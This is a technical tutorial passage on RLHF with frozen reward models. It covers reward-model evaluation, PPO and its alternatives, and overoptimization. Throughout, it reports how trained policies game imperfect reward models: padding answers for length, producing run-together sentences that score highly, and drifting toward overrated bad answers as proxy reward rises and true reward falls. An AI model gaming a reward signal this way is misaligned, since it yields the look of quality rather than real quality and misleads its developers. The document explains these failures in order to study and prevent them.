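Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, or three doublings, adds a little over three points. If the trend continued, the next point would require another 64,000 comparisons, or about $83,000 at the $1.30 each that Banerjee and colleagues estimated. A larger reward model needs no new labels but adds computation to every episode of reinforcement learning. These figures come from one summarization task with fairly uniform posts. On a broad range of requests, new comparisons may help more because they can cover kinds of prompts that the existing ones miss.

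Larger reward models can have advantages that their accuracy doesn't measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter one, answer lengths stayed much more stable, and the policy's accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 3% higher. This is a reason to reconsider the small reward model in InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues chose partly because their largest ones were hard to train.

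### Tests before freezing

Holding out a group of labelers, as Ouyang and colleagues did, shows whether the reward model has learned the tastes of particular people. This test and several others take little time and compute compared with a failed reinforcement learning run.

**Calibration.** A reward model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often labelers make each choice. To check this, a team can group held-out pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores. Labelers should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the gap is about 1, and about 95% of the time when it is about 3.

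Accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Two reward models can both pick the labeler's choice 73% of the time, one always with a score gap of 1 and the other always with a gap of 3. The first has an average loss of about 0.58. The second has an average loss of about 0.86, which is worse than giving every answer the same score, because its wrong predictions are so confident. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the scores, so the second model would change the policy much more on equally weak evidence. If a model is overconfident by the same factor everywhere, dividing all its scores by a constant corrects this without changing the ranking.

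A reward model should be tested separately on prompts that have several equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are both correct, and a large gap between their scores would teach the policy an arbitrary preference. Malik and colleagues included 102 such prompts in their benchmark. A reward model does well on them if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct ones.

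**Small, meaningful edits.** When two answers differ in many ways, it is hard to tell why one scored higher. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with as few changes as possible, then had other people compare the versions. This second group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model gave the edited version the higher score 79.4% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time. One edit changed "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex" and raised the score by 0.69, which corresponds to odds of about two to one in favor of the edited version. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

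**Artificially bad answers.** The same researchers also tested the reward models on summaries they had deliberately made worse. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, they added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The smaller reward model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3% of the time. About two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concerned relationships, and many of those did ask for advice, so the model had probably learned to reward the question. The larger model scored the unaltered summary higher 74.5% of the time, but it did worse on another test. When a summary consisted of the post's title, the larger model scored a single copy above a doubled one only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. A team should therefore rerun all these tests on the reward model it intends to freeze, even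 if a smaller version has passed them.

**Length bias.** Longer answers often contain more useful information, so a reward model's preference for length is a bias only if it is stronger than people's. Stiennon and colleagues looked at edits that improved a summary while making it shorter. People preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. The appendix gives slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%. For edits that made a summary longer, the appendix reports nearly equal rates for people (88.6%) and the reward model (89.2%), so the model differed from people mainly when the better summary was shorter.

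Overall accuracy largely hides this problem, because quality and length don't conflict so clearly in most pairs. The problem was worse in the smaller reward model. On pairs from the trained policy, this model scored the longer summary higher 62.0% of the time, while labelers chose the longer one 55.8% of the time. It agreed with labelers on 57.4% of these pairs, barely better than always choosing the longer summary.

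Before the set of comparisons is frozen, a team that finds a bias toward longer answers can collect more pairs in which the shorter answer is better and refit the reward model. Afterward, the team can only work around the bias.

### Why accuracy predicts the trained policy imperfectly

A reward model's benchmark score is an unreliable basis for choosing it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on RewardBench, then the main benchmark, tended to give worse results after RLHF.

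Malik and colleagues designed a harder successor to RewardBench, in which most categories give each prompt one correct answer and three incorrect ones. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, and benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. They then trained policies with PPO against 17 of the reward models. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but those with reasonable scores, from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies of about the same quality.

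However, results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different starting models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. This matters for teams that want to use a public reward model to avoid collecting comparisons. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished one.

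#### The test answers may not resemble the policy's

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. Some pairs came from the policy they were about to train, and the rest from UltraFeedback, which contains answers written by other models. The researchers used an existing reward model in place of human judgment so they could measure the "true" reward exactly.

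| Share of prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The reward model trained without pairs from the policy looks best of the five on the public dataset but is the worst on the answers it would have to score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at training a policy, and that the policy's score tended to rise without its answers getting better. The reward models trained with 50% or 75% of their pairs from the policy were close to the best on both tests, which supports adding some comparisons of answers from a team's own model to a public dataset.

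#### Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps

The last column of the table shows how much a reward model's scores vary across answers the policy is likely to give to the same prompt. Razin and colleagues first put all the reward models on a common scale, so the differences don't come from some models using larger numbers.

A reward model that scores three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them correctly, but it gives the policy a very weak training signal. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the rewards across the policy's answers, raised to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls to a thousandth, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. An offline run has a fixed number of updates, so it may end before an accurate reward model with low variance has improved the policy much.

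To test this, the researchers built a sixth reward model that ranked all answers perfectly but had a variance of only 0.111. In training, the true reward rose significantly more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated strongly with variance (0.83) and negatively with accuracy on the policy's own answers (−0.28). A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best (0.94). These correlations come from a handful of reward models, and the artificial one accounts for much of the negative correlation, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the less accurate models stopped improving the policy sooner and could start to make it worse. High variance isn't enough either. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own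 score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can hold for all policies. Variance also helps explain why benchmarks are more useful when the reward model is used to pick the best of several answers. That task uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

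#### Some mistakes matter more than others

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes which mistakes change the outcome of training. In the simplest version of the paper's model, training pushes an answer up at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average reward.

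Suppose a mediocre answer has a probability of 0.3 and an advantage of 0.2, while an excellent one has a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of 0.9. The mediocre answer gains at a rate of 0.06 and the excellent one at 0.009, so the policy moves toward the mediocre answer first and can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can therefore speed up learning. Mistakes about answers that score below the policy's average are usually harmless, since training makes those answers less likely anyway. Mistakes are dangerous when they give high scores to bad answers that the policy is likely to produce.

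The reward model's mistakes about very unlikely answers also make little difference at first. But the proof covers only a limited training time, and for longer training it requires those answers to be rarer at the start. If the reward model is frozen, a mistake that is harmless for the first thousand updates may matter later.

The mathematics assumes a much simpler policy than a language model, with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models, using versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

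#### A reward model can be right for the wrong reason

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out an explanation before choosing between two answers. Two of these models had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, for instance). The researchers used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests while the other's performance collapsed.

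The reward models' explanations suggest a possible cause of the collapse. A reward model comparing two replies to someone upset about a failed presentation might correctly choose the kinder one but give its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to write lists instead of being kind. On HelpSteer3, the reward model behind the collapse gave a reason that didn't match the reference explanation for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other reward model. Another language model wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, and two runs can't establish the cause. But when Lai and colleagues trained reward models to give better reasons as well as correct choices, the policies trained with them improved consistently.

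The reward models in InstructGPT output only a number, with no explanation. The nearest substitute is to score small edits and artificially bad answers, which change one feature at a time and so show which features affect the score.

Before freezing a reward model, a team can compare several candidates on pairs of answers sampled from its own supervised model at the temperature it will use in training. It can also measure how widely each candidate's scores vary on those answers. It can then briefly run reinforcement learning with the two or three best candidates and have people compare the resulting policies. The team uses these human judgments only to choose the reward model, not to train it.

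## Running a fixed number of reinforcement learning updates

After freezing the reward model, the team chooses a set of prompts, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of episodes, then starts the run. From then on, the only new data are the policy's answers and the reward model's scores for them.

### What the policy maximizes

Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used the same formula for the reward. An answer y to a prompt x earns the reward model's score minus the KL penalty:

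R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the supervised model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy is trained to raise the average of R over the prompts and its own answers.

Suppose the reward model gives an answer a score of 2.0 and the log ratio is 12. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 and the reward is 1.76. A log ratio of 12 means the policy is about 163,000 times as likely as the supervised model to write exactly this answer. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so in a 60-token answer each token would only have to become about 22% more likely on average.

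The average log ratio over the policy's answers is the KL divergence. A single answer can have a negative log ratio if the policy has become less likely to write it, and the penalty term then adds to its reward. At a β of 0.02, a divergence of 50 nats from the supervised model lowers the average reward as much as a one-point drop in score. At Stiennon and colleagues' β of 0.05, 20 nats has the same effect.

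Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

### The ideal solution

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple formula. For one prompt, the average reward is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

The score r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

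−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a set of probabilities:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The average reward is then β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The β log Z term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the reward is highest when π equals π\*. Lambert calls π\* the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*.

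Suppose the supervised model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the second scores one point higher. The ideal policy writes the second answer 23% of the time with β = 1 and 45% of the time with β = 0.5. With β = 0.02, the odds in favor of the second answer grow by a factor of e⁵⁰, and the ideal policy almost never writes the first. Even a lead of 0.1 points would raise the second answer's share to 94% at this β.

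At InstructGPT's β, the ideal policy would almost always choose the higher-scoring of two responses, even when their scores differ very slightly, and many such differences are errors in the reward model. A run of a few thousand updates is unlikely to reach that policy, so both β and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves.

Doubling all the scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, so a β from another project is only a rough guide unless the two reward models' scores have a similar spread.

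Ouyang and colleagues had people rate policies trained with different values of β. The best values were between 0.01 and 0.02, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. Ziegler and colleagues had instead set a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β. If the divergence was 10% above the target, β rose by 1% at the next step, and it could change by at most 2% per step. Runs with different random seeds ended up at about the same distance from the supervised model, which made them easier to compare. According to Lambert, most later work went back to a small fixed β or, for many reasoning models, dropped the penalty.

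### One iteration of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. Earlier policy gradient methods usually took one gradient step on each batch of experience and then threw the batch away. PPO can take several. It alternates between collecting a batch and training on it, and one such round is an iteration. For a language model, an iteration involves four networks:

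| Network | Job | Does it change during the run? | Size in InstructGPT (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion |
| Supervised model | Provides the reference probabilities for the KL penalty | No | Same as the policy |
| Reward model | Scores finished answers | No | 6 billion |
| Value function | Predicts the reward still to come from an unfinished answer | Yes | 6 billion |

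Each iteration starts with the program drawing a batch of prompts (512 for InstructGPT) and the policy sampling one answer to each. The program must store the probability the policy gave to each token for later use. The reward model then scores each finished answer together with its prompt.

Next, the supervised model computes its own probability for every token in the same answers. Each token's reward is −β times its log ratio, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. These rewards add up to R(x, y), since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Applying the penalty at each token gives the algorithm information about where in the answer the policy moved away from the supervised model.

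The score itself arrives only at the end, so the program has to work out which tokens deserve credit for it. The value function helps with this. Suppose the policy is summarizing the post about the first date, and the value function expects a further reward of 1.2. The policy writes "cycling", and the estimate rises to 1.5. If the penalty for this token is 0.01, the token has done better than expected by

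δ = −0.01 + 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.29

The token's advantage combines this surprise with the ones that follow, giving less weight to later ones:

A = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, a token gets credit only for the immediate change in the value function's estimate, so any error in that estimate directly affects training. With λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the estimate. This is noisier, because it depends on everything the policy wrote afterward, but it is right on average. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95. In a 48-token summary, the gap between the reward and the value estimate at the last token therefore counts toward the first token's advantage at about 9% of its full weight.

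The program then changes the policy's parameters to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. For each token, it compares the current probability with the stored one. If ρ is the first divided by the second, A is the advantage and ε is the clip setting, PPO maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. InstructGPT's ε was 0.2. Take a token with an advantage of +1 whose ratio has already reached 1.3. The first term is 1.3 and the second is 1.2, so the formula gives 1.2. Raising the probability further would leave this at 1.2, so the token no longer pushes the policy in either direction.

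If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 1.3, the policy has made a bad token more likely. The unclipped term is −1.3 and the clipped term is −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so training pushes the token's probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move too far in the right direction but still lets training reverse a move in the wrong one.

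The value function trains on the same batch by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and targets based on the rewards that followed. The program then discards the answers, and the updated policy generates new ones.

The clip restrains how far the policy moves within one iteration, while the KL penalty restrains how far it moves from the fixed supervised model over the whole run. The clip alone can't prevent a large total change, because it is measured from the policy at the start of each iteration. A token that becomes 20% more likely in each of ten iterations ends up about six times as likely as before, without ever exceeding the clip's limit.

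Language models may hardly need the clip. It mattered much more in Schulman and colleagues' tests on seven simulated robot tasks, where the policies started from random parameters. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with a clip of 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained language models of about 7 billion parameters in *Back to Basics* and found that the clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average. Removing it did not hurt the results and may have slightly improved them. A supervised model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so a single batch rarely destabilizes it. In the same experiments, the reward rose steadily as λ increased from 0 to 1, which suggests that noisy advantages were less of a problem than biased ones.

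### InstructGPT's budget

Ouyang and colleagues trained all InstructGPT policies for 256,000 episodes, in 500 iterations of 512 episodes each. They split each iteration's batch at random into 8 minibatches of 64 episodes and took one gradient step on each, for a total of about 4,000 updates. Each of the about 31,000 prompts came up about eight times, and the policy wrote a new answer each time.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work with openly available models and published their code. Their settings followed the original ones closely, apart from the learning rate, and give a second example of a complete budget:

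| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Episodes per iteration | 512 | 512 |
| Iterations | 500 | About 1,950 |
| Updates per iteration | 8, in one pass over the batch | 4, each on the whole batch |
| Total updates | About 4,000 | About 7,800 |
| Times each prompt comes up | About 8 | About 8.6 |
| β | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clip | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.7 |

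The number of updates alone is a poor guide to how far a policy will move. Ouyang and colleagues tried minibatches of 32 episodes instead of 64, which would double the number of updates for the same answers. The smaller minibatches worked slightly better, but the team kept 64 because it used the hardware more efficiently. The size of each update matters too. Without the pretraining text described below, every run of the 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter policies with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

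InstructGPT's learning rate started at a tenth of its peak, rose over the first 10 iterations, and then stayed constant. The program also kept a running average of the policy's parameters. At each step, the new average was 0.992 times the old average plus 0.008 times the current parameters. This average mostly reflects about the last 125 steps and smooths out the effect of individual batches.

The team set the number of episodes and the batch size in advance. It tested longer runs only on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where training for more than 256,000 episodes did not help. It did not determine whether larger models or more prompts would change this.

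Ouyang and colleagues added no human labels during the run. They did use human ratings of finished policies to choose β, the batch size, the learning rate and the final checkpoint, but they did not train the reward model on these ratings.

Reinforcement learning used much less compute than pretraining. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

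### Regressions on public benchmarks

The first InstructGPT policies got better at what customers asked for and worse at some other things. Ouyang and colleagues tested them on public benchmarks and found clear losses, especially in reading comprehension and translation. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
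|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with reasoning about numbers) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The reward is computed only on answers to the training prompts. All the model's skills share the same parameters, so the updates can weaken a skill that these prompts rarely call for, and the reward would barely change.

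The remedy, which Ouyang and colleagues called PPO-ptx, is to keep pretraining the model during reinforcement learning. It adds a term to the objective:

γ × (average log probability that the policy gives to pretraining text)

For every episode, the program drew eight pretraining examples from GPT-3's training data, about two million in all. For each minibatch, it computed the PPO gradient and the gradient for the pretraining text, multiplied the second by γ = 27.8, and added the two before updating the parameters. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more recovered the lost performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes. Unless Ouyang and colleagues say otherwise, "InstructGPT" means the models trained this way.

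Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, a seemingly simpler solution, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. Even with a β of 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, scores on the two reading benchmarks did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty measures changes only in the policy's own answers to the training prompts, which may have little to do with how it handles a passage from DROP.

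Mixing in pretraining text made little difference to labelers' preferences, but it doubled the training time and undid some of the gains in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the smallest model gave truthful and informative answers 52% of the time with plain PPO but 29% with the mixture, and the largest model fell from 75% to 69%. GPT-3 models of the same sizes scored 19% and 25%. The mixture also only partly reversed the decline in benchmark scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model scored 27.5 on DROP before any fine-tuning, 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 13.1 after PPO and 15.2 after PPO-ptx, so most of the loss came before reinforcement learning.

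The team also trained a separate supervised model as the policy's starting point for this step. They made two passes over the human-written answers, instead of the usual 16, and mixed in 10% pretraining text. Lambert describes additions like these as scaffolding, which stabilizes one generation of models but which developers often drop in the next.

### Details that decide whether a run works

Two programs can implement the same formulas and give very different results. Lambert warns that the hardest bugs in reinforcement learning for language models are silent. A program that leaves the wrong tokens out of the loss, for example, still runs and produces plausible training curves. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 details they had to get right, and several of these apply to any pipeline with a frozen reward model.

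Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time it processes the answer. The ratios in PPO then differ from 1 before the policy has changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. As a check, all the ratios should be almost exactly 1 in the first update of each iteration, and the KL divergence should be almost exactly 0 at the start of the run.

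The program must also read the reward model's score at the marker that ends the answer. The reward model produces a number at every token, but its training used only the one at this marker. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the number was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end marker. An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score. Huang and colleagues gave such answers a fixed reward of −1, which also taught the policy to finish in time. The policy can learn this only if it sometimes writes the marker before reinforcement learning starts. Many programs use the same marker to pad short examples to a common length and then exclude all padding from the supervised model's training. This also excludes the real end markers, so the model never learns to stop.

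The value function should start as a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT. A randomly initialized value function would give useless advantage estimates in the first iterations and could damage the policy before the value function learned anything. Stiennon and colleagues kept the parameters of the value function and the policy completely separate because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the policy's pretrained abilities early in training.

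PPO programs usually shift and scale the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some also divide the rewards by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues scaled the rewards this way, the summaries got shorter and a language model acting as judge chose them less often.

With these details in place, their best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5. But correct code could still produce a bad policy. Two runs with 1-billion-parameter models reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At a β of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted about 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. PPO had increased the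 reward as intended, but the reward model gave these summaries high scores.

### Simpler algorithms in PPO's place

PPO's value function takes up memory, needs its own training and is a common source of errors. Most of the algorithms that now compete with PPO don't have one.

The oldest of them, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. It treats the whole answer as a single action and changes the parameters in the direction

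(R(x, y) − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The baseline b is typically the average reward so far. An answer that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely. Every token in the answer gets the same credit. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that little is lost by this, because the reward model scores only complete answers anyway.

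The average reward is a crude baseline, since some prompts earn higher scores than others whatever the policy writes. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has the policy write several answers to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also samples a group of answers, but it subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clip, while RLOO does not, as *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) points out. For four answers to one prompt, the calculation looks like this:

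| Reward | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.33 | −1.33 | −1.41 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 1.67 | +1.33 | +1.41 |

The two look almost the same here, but they behave differently when the rewards are close together. If the four rewards were 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.01, the RLOO advantages would shrink to a hundredth of their size and the GRPO advantages would not change. GRPO can therefore learn faster from a reward model whose scores vary little, but it also gives full weight to differences that may be only noise. In the formula printed in *Language model reinforcement learning at a glance*, GRPO also averages over the tokens of each answer, so each token in a long bad answer is pushed down less than each token in a short one.

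Ahmadian and colleagues compared several algorithms using the same reward model for each combination of task and starting model. They had GPT-4 judge the answers against the reference answers in the datasets. One task was Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries, and the other was dialogue from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won:

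| Algorithm | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

The simpler algorithms can clearly compete with PPO, but PPO may have underperformed here. In the dialogue task with Llama, its answers averaged only about 16 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, which suggests something went wrong in that run. Huang and colleagues got nearly 80% from PPO on the same summarization task with a model of the same family and size. They used a different judge, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the large gap fits their view that PPO's performance depends heavily on its implementation.

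Sampling several answers per prompt also means that a fixed number of episodes makes fewer passes through the prompts. If InstructGPT had sampled four answers each time it used a prompt, its 256,000 episodes would have covered its 31,000 prompts about twice instead of eight times.

GRPO has spread fastest. It first appeared in 2024 in DeepSeekMath, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the dominant choice for training reasoning models. GRPO replaces only the value function, so it still needs a reward model to score each answer when training on human preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says that GRPO needs no estimated reward model, which is true when a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes REINFORCE++, which has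 no value function but keeps PPO's clip and the token-by-token KL penalty.

Recipes for reasoning models are also a poor guide to whether to use a KL penalty in offline RLHF. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models were trained without one in 2026, but he notes that rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models are. A team with a frozen reward model therefore has more reason to keep the penalty.

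Asghari and colleagues describe a recent offline RLHF run that uses neither PPO nor GRPO. For each pair of answers from the current policy, the reward model gives the probability p that a person would prefer the first. The first answer gets a signal of p − ½ and the second gets ½ − p. If the answers score 2.0 and 1.0, p is 0.731 and the signals are +0.231 and −0.231. No signal can exceed ½ in size, so one extremely high score can't dominate an update. With 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, one pass takes 3,125 updates, fewer than InstructGPT's 4,000.

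Their KL penalty also has a different reference point, a running average of the policy's own recent parameters rather than the supervised model. This average follows the policy as it trains, so the penalty slows the policy's drift but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go.

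## What happens when the policy drifts from the data

A frozen reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared, but reinforcement learning moves the policy away from those answers. This movement is called drift. Early in a run, drift usually comes with better answers. The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is the quality that the people whose judgments matter would assign. If drift goes on long enough, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Training past that point is called overoptimization.

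### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and PPO reinforces it in either case. As training shifts probability toward high-scoring answers, overrated answers make up a growing share of the policy's output.

Random errors alone would make the proxy reward too optimistic, but they would not make the policy worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where a score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

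s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. The policy still improves, but only half as much as its scores do.

The true reward falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after more text stops helping. In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one.

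In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) analyze the problem as a shift from the supervised model's answers to the policy's. Fitting the reward model finds the parameters that work best on the supervised model's answers. After the first update, the policy gives slightly different answers, and other parameters would generally work better on those. Even unlimited comparisons of the supervised model's answers wouldn't remove this mismatch. Ackermann et al. assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, which is safe to assume for a language task.

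A toy problem illustrates the effect of this drift. Each "answer" is a point on a plane, and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, ranked points near the starting policy accurately. Its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method from a statistical perspective, traces this problem to the order of the steps, since RLHF first estimates the objective from data and then chooses a policy to maximize that estimate.

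### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is bad but overrated by the reward model.

| Answer | Supervised model's probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 3 | −1 |

The reward model scores A and B exactly right. A thousand pairs sampled from the supervised model would contain C only about twice, so the comparisons provide little data for correcting C's score.

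The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each supervised probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the total. With β = 0.5, the three products are 0.6, 0.399 × e² = 2.948 and 0.001 × e⁶ = 0.403. They add up to 3.952, so the policy gives A 15.2% of the time, B 74.6% and C 10.2%. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| | Supervised model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
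| Probability of A | 60.0% | 35.2% | 15.2% | 0.3% |
| Probability of B | 39.9% | 63.6% | 74.6% | 11.8% |
| Probability of C | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10.2% | 87.9% |
| Proxy reward | 0.402 | 0.672 | 1.052 | 2.755 |
| True reward | 0.398 | 0.624 | 0.644 | −0.761 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 5.80 |
| Reward model's accuracy on pairs of different answers | 99.6% | 95.1% | 55.3% | 0.4% |

The proxy reward rises each time β is lowered and is highest for the worst policy. The true reward peaks at about 0.69, when β is near 0.63, and is falling by β = 0.5. Someone who compared only β = 1 and β = 0.5 would see both rewards rise and might reasonably lower β again.

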